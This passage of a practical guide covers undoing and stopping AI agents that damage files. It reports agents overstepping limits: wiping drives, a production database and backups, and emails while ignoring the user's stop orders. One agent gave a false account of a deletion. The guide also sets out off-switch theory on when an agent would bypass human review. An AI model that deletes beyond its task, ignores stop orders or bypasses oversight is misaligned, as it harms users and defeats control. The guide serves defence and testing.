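| Staging | The agent's changes, held apart from the real files | Effects on other systems | Not the originals, if staging covers every folder the agent can change |

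Commands such as `rm` and `del` normally bypass the recycle bin, where office workers may expect to find files an agent has deleted. Stan Ventures recounts how Google's Antigravity agent tried to clear a project's cache and emptied the user's D: drive instead. The agent wrongly said that the files had bypassed the bin because of the `/q` option. That option only suppresses a confirmation prompt, and Windows deletion commands skip the bin with or without it.

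The user then tried a file-recovery program, which couldn't bring back the photos and videos. Such programs often fail on modern solid-state drives because Windows and Linux usually signal to the drive that a deleted file's space is free, and the drive may then erase the contents. The CyberSec Guru blames this mechanism, called TRIM, for the failed recovery in another case, where a deletion that began in a Linux environment spread to the computer's Windows drives.

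Git protects only work that somebody has committed, and an agent can use Git itself to discard the rest. YoloFS's *Design and implementation* names two commands that can do this, `git reset --hard` and `git clean`. Restoring the project's files from Git also doesn't undo changes to Git hooks, the small programs that run when someone commits or uploads work. Docker warns that these changes don't appear in Git's usual comparison.

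Some file systems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take snapshots of a whole folder tree. Zhong and colleagues point out that such a snapshot combines everyone's changes, so rolling back the whole tree may discard work unrelated to the agent. A ZFS rollback also discards the later changes that would show what went wrong. Copying one file out of the snapshot avoids both problems.

A backup is separate only if the agent's login can't change it, and PocketOS's backups weren't separate by that standard. A synchronised cloud folder isn't separate either, because syncing copies deletions too, although many services keep old versions for a while.

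### Checkpoints and shell commands

Many agent products save checkpoints automatically so the operator can restore files to an earlier point in the session. In most of the products below, the checkpoints don't cover shell commands, which can do some of the worst damage.

Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every prompt from the operator, but Anthropic states that checkpoints track only changes made with the agent's editing tools. If the agent changed files only through the shell, the rewind menu offers to restore the conversation but not the files. Rewinding also doesn't undo most edits by subagents (other agents that take on part of the job) or restore linked files.

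In auto mode, the classifier doesn't review ordinary edits in the working folder, but the user can undo them. It does review most shell commands, but undo doesn't cover these, so neither safeguard helps if the classifier misses a harmful one. Ordinary edits by most subagents also have neither safeguard.

Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that checkpoints in the code editor VS Code don't reverse completed terminal commands. Tabnine, which makes another coding agent, says the same of its command-line product and adds that the product makes no checkpoints when the operator has switched approvals off. Without approval prompts, these operators rely entirely on being able to undo mistakes, yet they have no checkpoints to restore.

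Cline, an agent that works inside code editors, keeps a "shadow" Git repository separate from the operator's own and saves the project's files there after every edit and every command, according to Cline's *Checkpoints*. It therefore also covers changes that shell commands make inside the project.

GitHub contradicts itself about what rewinding restores in Copilot CLI, its command-line agent. It says in one part of its documentation page that rewinding restores only the files Copilot changed, but warns further down that rewinding restores the entire workspace, undoing changes from shell commands as well. The warning is probably left over from an older design, because it also appears in the documentation from June, when Copilot CLI did save the whole workspace.

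| Product | Do checkpoints cover shell commands? | Other limits | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Keeps the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, for about 30 days by default | 22 September 2026 |
| VS Code | No | Can't reverse network requests or deployments | 12 November 2026 |
| Copilot CLI | Unclear | Skips files over 10 MB, and all files in a turn that changes more than 500 | 21 September 2026 |
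| Cline | Yes, inside the project | May slow down very large projects | May 2026 |
| Tabnine CLI | No | Can't restore selected files | Undated |

Even broad checkpoints are useless if the agent deletes them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent with two kinds of undo. It has a list of recent edits, which misses shell commands, and a shadow repository like Cline's, which the harness updates after every step that changes files. But that repository is in the operator's home directory, so the clean-up that deleted Guillemot's home directory would have deleted it too.

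### How YoloFS holds changes back

With staging, the real files stay as they are until the operator accepts the agent's changes. Some products use similar words for a weaker control. VS Code lists an agent's edits as "pending" and lets the operator keep or undo them, but Microsoft explains that these edits are already saved to disk.

Turso, a database company, offers a staging tool called AgentFS. In its demonstration, an agent deletes a file and reports success, but the real file stays in place. The start-up message labels the project folder "copy-on-write", meaning changes go to a copy. It lists four other locations in the user's home directory as writable without that label, so an operator should check whether the agent can change those directly.

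YoloFS, the research file system that can also ask about access path by path, stages changes across the whole computer. It works like this:

1. The operator sets up the harness to run the agent's commands inside YoloFS, which sits between the agent and the ordinary file system. The agent sees the usual folders.
2. When the agent creates or changes a file, YoloFS puts the new contents in a separate store.
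3. A map, which Zhong and colleagues call the override tree, records what the agent should see at each path. This may be a file in the store, an original file or nothing.
4. YoloFS adds every change to that map to a journal, with a note of what was there before.
5. After each command, YoloFS marks a snapshot in the journal and shows the agent what the command changed. If the agent later edits a staged file again, YoloFS writes to a new copy and keeps the earlier version.
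6. The agent can go back to any snapshot. The abandoned changes stay in the journal, so the operator can still inspect them, and the agent can return to them if going back was the mistake.
7. At the end, the operator reviews the net changes and accepts them, discards them or leaves them staged. YoloFS rejects any attempt by the agent to accept its own changes.

Suppose a folder contains `june.xlsx` and `old.xlsx`. The agent deletes `old.xlsx` with one command, then renames `june.xlsx` to `report.xlsx` with another.

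| Event | What the agent sees | New journal entry | Real folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `june.xlsx`, `old.xlsx` | None | `june.xlsx`, `old.xlsx` |
| Deletion | `june.xlsx` | Deleted `old.xlsx`; the original was there before | Unchanged |
| Rename | `report.xlsx` | Renamed `june.xlsx` to `report.xlsx`; nothing had the new name before | Unchanged |
| The operator accepts | `report.xlsx` | None | `report.xlsx` |
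| Or the operator discards | `june.xlsx`, `old.xlsx` | YoloFS clears the journal | `june.xlsx`, `old.xlsx` |

YoloFS deletes `old.xlsx` only by marking that path as empty in its map. It renames `june.xlsx` by pointing `report.xlsx` at the original file without copying anything, so renaming a large file takes no longer than renaming a small one. The agent could also undo just the rename by returning to the snapshot taken after the deletion, which would restore the name `june.xlsx` and leave `old.xlsx` deleted.

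The operator has to read the final list carefully. In an example from the paper, an agent rewrites file `x`, deletes `y` and then renames `x` to `y`. The review shows `x` as deleted and `y` as modified. This is accurate, but "modified" could suggest a small edit when nothing of the old `y` remains.

### How well YoloFS worked

In each of Zhong and colleagues' 11 tasks with hidden side effects, a routine command such as a formatter or a clean-up also destroyed something. In the easiest tasks the harmful step was in a readable script, and in the hardest it was inside a compiled program whose source code the agent didn't have.

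Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Copilot did the same, though it asked on a different task. Gemini let the damage happen in 9 tasks and failed to run the command in 2. Codex asked in every task whether it could run the command outside its sandbox, but didn't mention the hidden damage.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In one, without being told to look for destructive changes, it found that a code-checking program had "deleted two files", judged this unusual and restored the earlier snapshot.

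In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage as part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original folder. An installation script replaced the project's settings with standard ones. A repair program reset the configuration files. YoloFS kept all these changes staged, so a person could still have rejected them.

YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* counts this as catching the damage in 11 out of 11 tasks. That is generous, because nobody reviewed the three staged sessions, and reviewers often approve changes that look reasonable. The real files were safe at that point, but keeping them safe would have depended on the operator.

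The 8 out of 11 is also a rough figure, since the true rate on tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 90%. The researchers deliberately kept the projects tiny, 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot. In the larger test in *Shall We Approve?*, agents using YoloFS failed to correct the damage in about a third of similar tasks.

The test with 112 simple file tasks shows how much YoloFS gets in the way of ordinary work.

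| Set-up | Tasks completed | Questions per task | Questions per task inside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

YoloFS asks fewer questions than Claude Code mainly because it doesn't need to ask about work inside the project, where the operator can reject the changes later. Outside the project, the average was 0.9 questions with YoloFS and 1.1 without it. The count includes only questions that held up the agent, not the review at the end.

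YoloFS hardly slowed the computer down. The time to read and write a large file stayed within about 2% of normal, and Zhong and colleagues found no slowdown in normal file operations as hundreds of snapshots accumulated. In a realistic programming job, accepting changes to more than 100,000 files added 3.5 seconds.

Most offices can't use YoloFS yet, because it is a research prototype that runs as part of the Linux kernel and so doesn't work on an ordinary Windows computer. It also covers only files that the agent reaches through the file system of the computer running YoloFS, so it couldn't have restored PocketOS's database.

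Being able to undo mistakes also helps agents finish their work. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 82 long engineering tasks. Agents that could return to an earlier checkpoint completed more of them than agents that had to carry on from the damaged state, start again, or submit each action to a safety model. But the agent decides when to go back, so this system gives the operator no control right.

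### What no copy can restore

If an agent sends a password to a stranger, someone has to change the password so that the disclosed one no longer works. A client's medical history can't be changed to make the disclosed information useless.

A sent message is just as final. Some email services can hold a message back for a few seconds, but after that the sender can only send a correction.

Whether a deleted remote record can be recovered depends on the service that held it. Microsoft advises people to use the service's own recovery controls. Whoever gives the agent access should look these up first. Some products can also undo changes to a database. Replit, which hosts the apps its agent builds, lets users restore an app's database along with its code, and move forward again if they have gone back too far.

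*Planarian* (2026) describes a research system that saves local files together with the state of the remote services an agent has changed, even if a service has no snapshot feature of its own. Rolling back could then undo both a new file and the database update that went with it, but not what a customer did after seeing the wrong record.

An agent's effects on colleagues are easy to overlook because they leave no trace in the folder. Suppose an agent puts a wrong cost in a price list, and a manager uses it to approve a discount. Restoring the price list corrects the file but not the discount, and may make the decision harder to explain because the version the manager used is gone. The operator should keep a copy of the faulty file, find out who opened it, and tell them.

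Rewinding can also cause an agent to repeat an action that has outside effects. If an agent emails an invoice and then damages a file, an operator might rewind both the files and the conversation to a point before the email. The agent then has no record of sending the invoice and may send it again. Claude Code and Cline can restore the files while keeping the conversation, which avoids this. Copilot CLI rewinds the conversation whenever it restores files, so the operator would have to tell the agent what it has already sent.

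### When the operator edits the same files

People often keep working while an agent runs, sometimes in the same files. Suppose an agent starts on a price list at 10:00, a clerk corrects one price at 10:05, and at 10:20 the clerk finds that the agent has garbled the rest. Restoring the 10:00 version would undo the damage but also erase the clerk's correction.

GitHub has tried two ways of handling this. In June 2026, according to GitHub, rewinding Copilot CLI restored the whole workspace to an earlier snapshot, which undid the operator's own edits and deleted every file created since. The operator couldn't reverse the rewind. The clerk would have lost the correction and anything else they had saved in the workspace since 10:00.

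The newer design skips any file that no longer matches what Copilot last wrote. If the clerk made the correction after Copilot's last change, both the correction and the garbled prices remain. This is still the better design, because the clerk can repair the file by hand if they read the message about skipped files.

Claude Code's checkpoints normally don't include the operator's own edits to a file unless the session also changed that file. Restoring such a file could therefore remove the operator's work. In the Cursor forum thread *First class support for temporary changes*, one user complained that restoring a checkpoint sometimes reversed only some changes, especially after manual edits.

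Staging doesn't solve the problem either. When an operator accepts a session in YoloFS, the staged version of a file replaces the real one, which could erase a correction the operator made to the real file in the meantime. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions for other systems to resolve.

The clerk should save the current price list under a new name, then restore the 10:00 version and enter the correction again. Git can automatically combine two sets of edits to a text file if they affect different lines, but people usually have to combine spreadsheets by hand. It is easier to prevent the conflict by giving the agent its own copy of the folder or staying out of the folder until the agent has finished. In Docker's sandboxes, a separate Git branch gives less protection than a separate copy because, according to Docker, the agent can still reach the whole repository.

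### How much work each copy saves

The amount of work at risk depends on how often the system copies the files. If damage is equally likely at any moment, the average loss is half the working time between copies. For someone who works eight hours a day, that is four hours with a nightly backup and half an hour with hourly snapshots.

Suppose a clerk works on several files in one folder from 9:00 to 12:00 and again from 13:00. From 13:30 to 14:20 the clerk updates the price list, which nobody else has changed that day. An agent working in the same folder runs a command at 14:39, and at 14:40 its next command overwrites the price list by mistake. The table shows how much of the clerk's work is lost, assuming each copy includes the whole folder.

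| Latest good copy | Clerk notices at once and restores the folder | Clerk notices at 16:10 and restores the folder | Clerk restores only the price list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup, midnight | 4 hours 40 minutes | 6 hours 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Hourly snapshot, 14:00 | 40 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Snapshot per command, 14:39 | 1 minute | 1 hour 31 minutes | None |

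The per-command snapshot is by far the best option if the clerk notices at once, but if the clerk notices at 16:10, it matters more whether the tool can restore a single file. Restoring only the price list from last night's backup loses 50 minutes of work, while returning the whole folder to the 14:39 snapshot loses an hour and a half.

The nightly backup is still necessary, because snapshots on the same computer may disappear in the same deletion as the files. It should also keep several old versions, because with only one, the next night's backup would replace the good price list with the damaged one. A product's own checkpoints may also be gone if someone discovers the mistake two months later.

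### A restore test

Recovery often fails for reasons that nobody notices until they need to restore something. In August and September 2026, users posted threads on Cursor's forum with titles such as "Revert changes not actually reverting". These complaints don't show how often recovery fails, but an office can test its own recovery in under an hour.

1. Create a disposable folder with six files of the kinds the office uses, including a spreadsheet. Use the same settings as for real work, and keep a second copy of the folder somewhere the agent can't reach.
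2. Let the means of recovery make its copy. For Git this means committing the files, and for a backup it may mean waiting until the next day.
3. Have the agent change one file with its editing tool, then use shell commands to overwrite a second, delete a third and rename a fourth. Have it create a new file as well. Leave the fifth original file alone, and edit the sixth by hand after the agent has finished.
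4. Restore the folder without asking the agent for help, and time how long it takes.
5. Compare every file with the second copy.
6. From the agent's account, try to delete a disposable file in the place where the backups are kept.

The set-up passes if all of the following are true:

- The four files that the agent changed, deleted or renamed have their original names and contents.
- The file nobody touched is the same as before.
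- The file edited by hand still has that edit, or the tool gave a warning before removing it.
- The operator can tell which new file the agent created, even if the tool didn't remove it.
- The attempt to delete the disposable backup file failed.
- The restore was fast enough for the work that depends on it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with a machine-written summary, puts that company's outage at 30 hours.

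Checkpoints often restore only the files that the agent changed with its editing tool. The office can still use such checkpoints for small corrections, but before it lets the agent run shell commands on real files, it needs another recovery method that passes the test. The test is worth repeating after each major update, since a product can change what it restores, as Copilot CLI did between June and September.

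## Stopping a running agent and overriding its decisions

An operator who stops an agent early has less to restore afterwards, but "stop" means different things in different products. In OpenClaw, `/stop` ends the current job, discards waiting messages and stops any subagents the job had started. In Nous Research's Hermes agent, `/stop` kills all running background processes, according to the company's *Slash Commands Reference*. An operator who moves from one product to the other could type the same command and leave something running.

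### Five ways to intervene

Suppose an agent is moving 40 spreadsheets into an archive folder and will then update an index that lists where each one is. The operator intervenes when 25 have moved.

| Intervention | What it requires of the harness | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hold the next tool call and keep the conversation | The current command usually finishes, so all 40 files move, but the index lists the old locations |
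| Stop | End the running command, everything it started and any subagents | 25 files are in the archive and 15 aren't; a file in transit may be incomplete |
| Take over | Stop the agent, keep it from resuming, and show the operator which steps it finished | The same as after a stop, until the operator finishes the job by hand |
| Revoke access | Nothing, because the operating system or online service refuses further requests | Much the same, but the agent keeps running, receives errors and may try another route |
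| Overrule one decision | Refuse one call and let the job continue | The refused call changes nothing, but earlier steps stay in place |

None of these five methods reverses a change the agent has already made. A pause leaves the folder in the tidiest state, but it does not stop a harmful command that is already running. Only revoking access still works if the harness has frozen. It can be slow to take full effect, because operating systems generally check permission when a program opens a file, so a program may keep writing to a file it already has open.

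The ordinary way to stop a coding agent can also leave a command running. A message typed into Claude Code normally waits for the current tool calls to finish. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* explains that Ctrl+Enter sends it at once, but if a shell command is running, Claude Code moves that command to the background, where it continues. An operator who types "stop deleting" and presses Ctrl+Enter may therefore get a quick reply from the agent while the deletion continues.

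Pressing Escape interrupts the agent, but Claude Code then immediately sends any messages the operator had queued, which can set the agent working again. The operator can first take back the queued messages by pressing the Up key, though few people would think to do so in an emergency.

When a command reaches its time limit, Claude Code normally moves it to the background instead of ending it, and in a local session a background command has no time limit. The operator has to stop it from a separate task list or exit the program. To stop background subagents, the operator must press a separate shortcut twice within three seconds, according to Anthropic. Closing the terminal window may not stop a background session, since Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes sessions that keep running with no terminal attached.

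An operator can make stopping simpler by turning off background commands with the setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BACKGROUND_TASKS`. A command then ends when it reaches its time limit. Long jobs such as large file conversions may need a higher limit, but that seems a minor inconvenience on a machine with important files.

### How much a fast deletion destroys before anyone reacts

In the September 2026 case, an agent's clean-up script followed linked folders into a developer's live project, and 55,550 files disappeared in 103 seconds, or about 540 a second. The table shows what a stop would have saved at that average rate.

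| Time from the first deletion to the actual halt | Files gone | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2,700 | 5% |
| 30 seconds | 16,200 | 29% |
| 60 seconds | 32,400 | 58% |

About 87% of the deleted files were live, so if the script deleted both kinds evenly, it would have deleted roughly 2,300 live files even with the five-second stop. But it may have deleted them unevenly. If it deleted Git's stored history early, a fast stop would have saved many files but not the means of restoring the others.

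Five seconds is also optimistic, because in that time the operator must notice the deletion, understand that it is wrong, find the control, and wait for the command to end. If the operator had been away from the screen, the agent would have deleted all the project's files before they returned.

Some deletions finish before an operator can stop them. PocketOS lost its database and backups to a single request, which could not be interrupted once Railway had accepted it. Slower deletions can leave time to intervene. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe quotes an agent's report that a Windows deletion command had been "running for 16+ minutes" and had removed the project's source code. The agent's figure may be wrong, but stopping such a command after the first minute could have saved a lot of the code.

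A stop control can limit harm that builds up over minutes and prevent the next command after a bad one. It can't replace an enforced limit or a separate copy of the files, because those protect the files during the seconds before anyone reacts.

### The mailbox that kept emptying

Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent lost her instruction to wait for approval and deleted her emails, slowly enough for her to object several times. Willison describes a screenshot of what happened when she noticed the deletions from her phone.

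At 6:00 PM Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and stopped it there. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident entry with a machine-written summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

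PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) reports that someone replied to Yue that the single word "stop" would have ended the job. She had never sent that word on its own. The magazine found this odd enough to raise the possibility that the story wasn't real, and no outside party seems to have verified it. But people tend to write sentences rather than single words when they panic, and there is a fairly ordinary explanation in OpenClaw's code for why her messages had no effect.

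OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the program then recognised a stop order only if the whole message matched `/stop` or one of six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. A match ended the job without involving the model. None of Yue's three orders matched, so if she was running that version, the program would have treated each as ordinary conversation.

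Just after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) published release notes for version 2026.2.24 that list additional stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". All three of Yue's orders now work, so her case likely prompted the change.

A longer list of stop phrases helps, but it has the same weakness as a list of forbidden commands, since nobody can predict everything a frightened person will type. The message has to match a phrase exactly, so "stop deleting my emails" still wouldn't count as a stop command. The list also changes. "Wait" was on it in February but is missing from the current list in OpenClaw's *FAQ*.

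By default, OpenClaw passes any other message to the model the next time the harness calls it, which is known as a "model boundary". The harness doesn't call the model while a command is running, so if the command is a loop that deletes a thousand emails, the model can't read "please stop" until the loop ends. Even if the model reads the message in time, it still has to interpret it correctly and choose to comply.

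A dependable stop has to end the process doing the damage, or cut off its access, without waiting for the model. Running to the Mac mini worked because Yue could end the process there. She might also have been able to use a phone to withdraw the agent's access to her mailbox through her Google account.

OpenClaw still relies on the model in one important case. Its documentation tells users to end a background process by asking the agent to run a kill command. This isn't a control right, because it depends on the agent complying. OpenClaw also has a command that shuts down the Gateway, the program that connects the agent to its chat channels. According to All Things How, people often confuse this command with `/stop`, which they type in a chat. The Gateway ignores `/stop` if the sender isn't on its approved list, so anyone who plans to stop an agent from a phone should check that list first.

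### Why an agent might accept being stopped

Nothing in Yue's account suggests that her agent was trying to avoid being stopped. A more capable agent might have a reason to resist, since it can't finish a task after someone switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would do better not to disable its off switch.

Their game has one agent, one person and one proposed action. The action is worth *U* to the person, and *U* may be negative. The agent wants to maximise the person's benefit but isn't sure what *U* is. It has three options:

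- It can act at once, bypassing the person, for an expected value of E[*U*].
- It can switch itself off, for a value of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then allows it or switches the agent off.

A person who judges correctly allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. The better of the other two options is worth max(E[*U*], 0). Because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, its average can't be lower than the value of either alternative. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks that both a good and a bad outcome are possible.

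Suppose an agent is considering merging two customer lists. It estimates a 60% chance that the merge is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20, because the lists may be separate for a legal reason that only the operator knows. Merging immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so an agent acting alone should do nothing, which has a value of 0. If the agent waits for the operator, who allows the merge only when it is beneficial, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

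The agent benefits from keeping the off switch working only because of what the person knows. If the switch were triggered at random, the agent would learn nothing from it and would have no positive reason to keep it working.

An obvious objection is that people judge imperfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, noting that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. How much this matters depends on how well the reviewer tells good actions from bad ones. If *g* is the chance that the reviewer allows a good action and *b* is the chance that they allow a bad one, waiting for their decision in the customer-list example is worth 6*g* − 8*b*.

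| Who decides | *g* | *b* | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 6.0 |
| Someone like the people in Yan's experiment who saw every prompt | 94% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Someone like Anthropic's 1,053 testers, if they allowed every good action | 100% (assumed) | 86% | −0.9 |

With a reviewer like Anthropic's testers, the agent would do better to drop the action than to ask for approval. An agent that is nearly sure it is right is more worrying. If it sees a 99% chance of gaining 10, acting at once has an expected value of 9.7. Waiting for a reviewer like those in Yan's experiment lowers that to 9.2, because that reviewer refuses 6% of good actions. An agent that cared only about expected value would then bypass the reviewer. Because a confident agent can still be wrong, it would be hardest to stop when its confidence was misplaced.

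The paper derives a general version of this trade-off for an agent whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The advantage of waiting is

*σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*),

where *π* is the person's chance of allowing an action, *π*′ is how steeply that chance rises as the action gets better, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess. Waiting pays when the agent is unsure and the person's answers track the value of the action. Someone who approves nearly everything has a *π*′ close to zero, so asking them achieves little.

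Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their calculations that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. They give the probability that a person allows an action as *π* = 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where *U* is the action's value to that person and *β* measures how erratic the person is. Under this formula, nobody allows a harmful action more than half the time, but Anthropic's testers allowed 86% of the harmful actions they reviewed. The formula accounts for noisy judgement but not for the habit of saying yes that approval prompts also seem to produce.

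A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), treats the original as a game of incomplete information, in which chance first sets the action's value and only the person learns it. This version doesn't need the bell curve, so it also covers cases with two possible outcomes, like the customer lists. It still assumes that the agent aims to maximise the person's benefit, which is much harder to guarantee in a real system.

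Making agents less sure of themselves can also make them less useful. In the original paper's simulations, an agent that was more uncertain than the evidence justified produced less value, and the loss was sharper when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers also warn that their result covers a single decision with the person as the agent's only source of information. An agent that could learn about *U* in another way might disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

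The theory gives operators a reason to prefer agents that treat a refusal as information, but not a reason to rely on them. The game models whether an agent that can disable its switch would do so. An office can often remove that ability, for example by running the agent under an account that can't change the harness or end the program that supervises it.

### Making a refusal last

Whether an agent should try another method after a refusal depends on what the operator objected to. Suppose an operator refuses an agent's request to delete 40 duplicate contracts with a script. If the operator objects to the script, moving the files to the recycle bin would be a reasonable second attempt. If the operator wants to keep the contracts, moving them to the recycle bin would override the refusal, as would overwriting them or asking a subagent to delete them.

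The harness can't determine from a bare "no" whether the operator refused the result or only the method. When an action is hard to reverse, it is safer to assume the operator refused the result, so the agent should ask before trying any other route to it. This adds one extra question if the operator objected only to the method, whereas wrongly making the opposite assumption would mean losing the contracts.

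Current agents don't respond consistently when an action is blocked. *Permission Modes*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code, shows logs of an agent that wasn't allowed to write a file outside its project. In Manual mode it tried once and explained the problem, while in accept-edits mode it tried again before giving up. These are single runs, so they show only that both responses occur. An employer can influence whether an agent retries. According to *Auto Mode*, another third-party guide, a small program that runs after each refusal by the classifier can send the model a message that it may retry with a different approach. That message makes sense only when the method was the problem.

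To make a refusal last, the operator has to record it outside the conversation. According to Anthropic, deny rules in Claude Code's settings block matching actions in every mode, including bypass. But a rule against the script would not stop the agent from overwriting the contracts or using a subagent. An operator who wants to keep the contracts should therefore make the folder that holds them read-only for the agent's account, which prevents all three.

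Subagents often start with only the task description that the main agent writes for them. If the description doesn't mention the operator's refusal, the subagent has no instruction to respect it. Claude Code's auto mode addresses part of this problem. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a third-party guide, explains that the classifier checks a subagent's task before it starts, applies the same rules to its actions, and reviews its full history at the end. A subagent can't choose a looser permission mode for itself. Anthropic adds that the classifier also reviews messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them. However, these checks depend on the classifier recognising that "archive the redundant contracts" is the job the operator has already refused.

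New limits also need to apply to sessions that are already running. Before version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, if an administrator turned auto mode off, sessions already using it stayed in auto mode until they ended. Sessions now leave auto mode as soon as they receive the new setting. An operator who tightens a rule in any other product should check whether it applies to the current job or only to the next one.

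### A stop test

An office can use a disposable folder and a harmless script to measure how well its stop control works. The script should change files rather than delete them, so that a mistake in the test does no damage.

1. Put 600 small numbered text files in a new folder. Prepare a script that adds a line to one file every half second, in order, which takes five minutes.
2. Have the agent run the script with the settings the office uses for real work.
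3. After about 20 seconds, give the order to stop, and write down the exact time on that computer's clock.
4. Wait until the five minutes are up. Then sort the files by the time of their last change.
5. Calculate the delay, which is the time of the last change minus the time of the order, and count the files that changed after the order.
6. Send the agent an unrelated question and check that it doesn't go back to the script.

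If the stop order came at 10:00:20 and the agent's last change at 10:00:24.5, the delay was 4.5 seconds, and the agent changed about nine files in that time. At the speed of the September deletion, the same delay would have let an agent delete about 2,400 files.

The office should repeat the test for each way someone might try to stop the agent: the stop key, a typed message, a message from a phone, and revoking the agent's access. It should also repeat the test with the script running in the background and with a subagent running the script. When a stop message is sent from a phone, a colleague at the computer can note the time.

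A stop key passes the test if the changes end within a second or two and don't resume. A typed message will probably fail to stop the script before it finishes, and staff should see that happen once before they need to stop a real job. If no method stops a background script, the office should either turn off background commands or keep written instructions beside the machine for ending the process from the operating system.

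## Who should hold which right: employee, employer and supplier

An employee may want to turn off an agent's background commands, but the employer may control that setting, and the supplier's next update may change what the setting does. A freelancer can settle most such questions alone, but in an office the operator is usually an employee, and the administrator, who acts for the employer, may want something different from the same agent.

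The employee knows the task, including which of two drafts the client signed, and will probably spend the evening rewriting the signed draft if the agent destroys it. The employer owns the business data, pays for the lost hours and answers to customers when records disappear. The supplier has never seen the office's files, but it knows from many customers how the agent tends to fail, and it chooses the defaults that most offices will keep.

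Each party can also gain by risking what belongs to the others. An employee may skip checks on customer records to finish early, and an employer may want overnight jobs to run on a machine that holds someone's unfinished work. A supplier that charges for usage earns more when agents run longer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. That may benefit customers, but it also means the agent consults its operator much less often.

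### How Claude Code divides the powers

Administrators can set the default permission mode for Claude Code sessions, but employees can pick another available mode at launch or during a session. If an administrator switches off auto mode or bypass mode in the managed settings, employees can't turn it back on. Employees can still add their own restrictions, such as switching off bypass mode in their own settings so they aren't tempted to use it. According to Anthropic, if a tool is denied at any level of the settings, it can't be allowed at another.

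An administrator can break this pattern by making the employer's permission rules the only ones that count. According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, Claude Code then ignores the employee's rules that forbid actions as well as those that allow them. An employee who had forbidden the agent to touch a folder of notes would lose that protection, perhaps without noticing. They could still stop a session or switch it to Manual mode.

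People who write add-ons, which Anthropic calls mods, are a fourth party. On a personal account with no employer settings, a mod can approve a call that the user's own rule refuses, so a freelancer who installs one has to trust its developer with the power to loosen limits. On a Team or Enterprise login, the refusal stands by default, though the organisation can change that.

Employers can also send settings to employees' machines through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* explains that in a terminal session, Claude Code asks the employee to approve settings that could pose a security risk. These include hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set moments. If the employee refuses, Claude Code exits, so they can't keep using it without the setting. Settings that only restrict the agent, such as a list of forbidden commands, need no approval.

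Claude Code can't show the approval question in the VS Code chat panel or the desktop app's Code tab, so the settings apply there for that run without the employee's agreement. Whether an employee is asked therefore depends on which interface they use.

The employer's control has gaps too. Anthropic warns that on a device the employer doesn't manage, a user can get around these settings without administrator rights. Employers get firmer control by installing the settings through a device-management system, because the operating system can then stop the user from editing the settings file.

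### Cowork, Windows and Copilot

An employer can't assume that limits set for one agent apply to another, even from the same supplier. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs on Claude Code, but according to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, it never fetches the Claude Code rules that an employer sets in Anthropic's admin console. The employer has to install the policy on each device, and even then the policy doesn't apply to Cowork sessions that run remotely on Anthropic's machines. This gap could matter, because Cowork destroyed 110 legal documents in one of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected.

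OpenAI's Codex also accepts a policy file that administrators enforce, according to the *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, which the security company PromptArmor offers to help employers write such files.

In Windows, an administrator must turn on the agent feature before any employee can use it, and the employee then decides whether each agent may open their personal folders. Microsoft's *Policy CSP WindowsAI* lists three settings for agent connectors, the links through which agents reach applications and system tools. The employer can leave the user in control (the default), force the connectors on, or force them off. The policy isn't available in the Pro edition of Windows, which many small firms use.

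The option to force connectors on lets an employer loosen a limit on the employee's behalf. This is somewhat at odds with Microsoft's principle that administrators should have no special access to an agent that acts for someone else. Microsoft could defend both, because setting connector policy isn't quite the same as having access to the agent, but an employee may not see much difference.

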